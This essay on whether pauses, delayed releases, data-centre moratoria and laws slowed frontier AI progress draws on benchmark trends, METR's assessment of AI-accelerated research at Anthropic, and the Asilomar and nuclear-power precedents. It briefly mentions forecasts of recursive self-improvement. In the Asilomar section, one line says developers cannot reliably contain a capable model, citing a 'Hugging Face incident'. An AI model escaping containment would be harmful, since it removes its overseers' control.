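METR's task horizons are a less precise guide. A model's 50% horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of that range is almost two doublings above the bottom, so if horizons double every three months, the uncertainty about this one model covers about six months of progress. METR also said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model had reached that length by then.

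Spending plans show no slowdown either. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the previous year's total at $410 billion. Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google, raised their plans further in July. These sums cover more than AI data centres. The companies also set their plans before September, so the plans can't show whether the autumn's calls for restraint had any effect.

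### One company's acceleration

The best evidence about progress inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

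The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

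Epoch's public scores help show why it matters to include other companies. Anthropic's best public score rose at about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. Some of that acceleration was catching up, because Anthropic's best model was three points behind GPT-5 at the start of the second period and held the record by the end. Over roughly the same period, the highest score from any company rose at about 15 points a year, close to the long-run trend.

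In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes METR's report much more seriously as a warning. He points out that the acceleration is clear only when one counts the unreleased models, and based on a naive extrapolation, he thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding.

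Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing what caused the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, making a company's progress easier to check could also speed up its rivals.

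### What happened after September 2026?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a different index, whose points are not comparable with Epoch's. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports 57 points for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model in September, and 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days later, scored 62. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's Astra at about a sixth of the price, $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. Lower prices could speed up adoption even if the best models stopped improving.

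Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index, so the frontier was still advancing in November. But a higher score does not mean a model can replace an employee. Epoch tried six models, including these two, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### How much is a six-week pause worth?

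At 14 points a year, a six-week halt to all progress would lose 14 × 6/52, or about 1.6 points. The second column of figures shows the loss if progress were twice as fast.

| Length of a complete halt | Points lost at 14 a year | Points lost at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Six months | 7 | 14 |
| One year | 14 | 28 |

Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points either side of its score. Every developer would have to stop completely for nearly 12 weeks before the lost progress exceeded that margin. A halt would be easier to detect from many models than from one, but a six-week delay at a single company could easily go unnoticed.

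The same delay can lose a company its lead while leaving the pace of the field almost unchanged. Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the usual rate. The Business Times quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", which it is in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The real effect of Anthropic's delay may be smaller than 1.6 points, because its researchers are still running smaller experiments. The top score also comes from the best model at any company, so a rival's release could hide the delay completely. The effect could be larger if each model helps to build the next, because starting one run six weeks late may then delay later models too. If progress is twice as fast by then, the same six weeks would mean a loss of 3.2 points.

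### What did the brakes delay?

The next table compares the clearest example of each kind of brake.

| What someone tried to slow | Clearest example | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks |
| A release | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Between two and a half and seven weeks |
| A building | The Texas pause on grid connections | Almost four months by late November |
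| Development, through a legal duty | Safety plans under California's SB 53 | None known |
| A use at work | The dockworkers' ban on full automation | Nearly six years, until September 2030 |

The estimate for the release assumes that customers were waiting for a better Astra rather than for GPT-6.1. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers may even have got a better model than the one OpenAI shelved.

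The longest delay in the table, the six years won by dockworkers, had the least effect on frontier models. The dockworkers could get six years because their employers wanted the ports open again and had no rival port operator on the same coast. An AI company that stopped training for six years would lose its business. The Texas pause could affect frontier models more, but only if developers couldn't find electricity elsewhere and were short of computing power when the buildings would have opened.

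### Did stopping rules speed AI up?

The accelerator coalition has stopped or postponed several rules, but it is hard to name a frontier model that arrived sooner as a result. Nobody knows whether the audits in SB 1047 would have delayed any releases. Researchers may be able to test whether audits cause delays by comparing how often companies release models before and after audits begin under Illinois's new law.

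Europe's postponed duties and Colorado's weaker law mainly concern the use of AI, so we expect any speed-up to appear in adoption. Falling prices also encourage adoption, so it would be hard to separate their effect from that of the legal changes.

The defeat of the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers first, doesn't seem to have sped up Chinese developers, since the approved H200 chips had not shipped by May 2026 and Nvidia later stopped selling them to China. Epoch AI's scores roughly show how far Chinese companies lagged. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, about one month after an American model first passed its score. The lag was more than seven months for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and about four months for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The scores have margins of error of two or three points, so these lags don't show a clear effect of export controls in either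 direction.

The top score has risen steadily since late 2024, through the veto, the failed moratorium on state laws, the new state laws and a lot of lobbying. Either none of these made much difference to capabilities or their effects roughly cancelled out, and we can't tell which from the index.

### Asilomar and nuclear power

Organised restraint has worked before, at least for a time. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers generally complied until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these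 into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the feared dangers did not appear.

Competition soon put the guidelines under strain. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the material and started again.

The Asilomar scientists had advantages that AI companies lack. Many depended on public grants, which a government agency could withdraw, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. They could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI developers have no equally reliable way to contain a capable model, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Their investors also expect a return on hundreds of billions of dollars.

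Nuclear power is closer to AI in its cost and the strength of the opposition. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never produced nuclear power. In the United States, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but placed no new orders for almost 30 years after 1978. Orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Protesters and stricter safety rules contributed to this, but so did slower growth in electricity demand and rising construction costs. Historians therefore face the same difficulty in separating politics from economics.

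France built dozens of reactors over the same period, so the opposition changed where people built nuclear power more than it stopped the technology. Similarly, neighbours can block a data centre and a developer can build it elsewhere. But a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it almost everywhere, whereas a French reactor could not supply most of the world with electricity. So a town that rejects a data centre can still have the resulting AI in its offices and schools, while Austria kept nuclear power out of Zwentendorf with a single vote.
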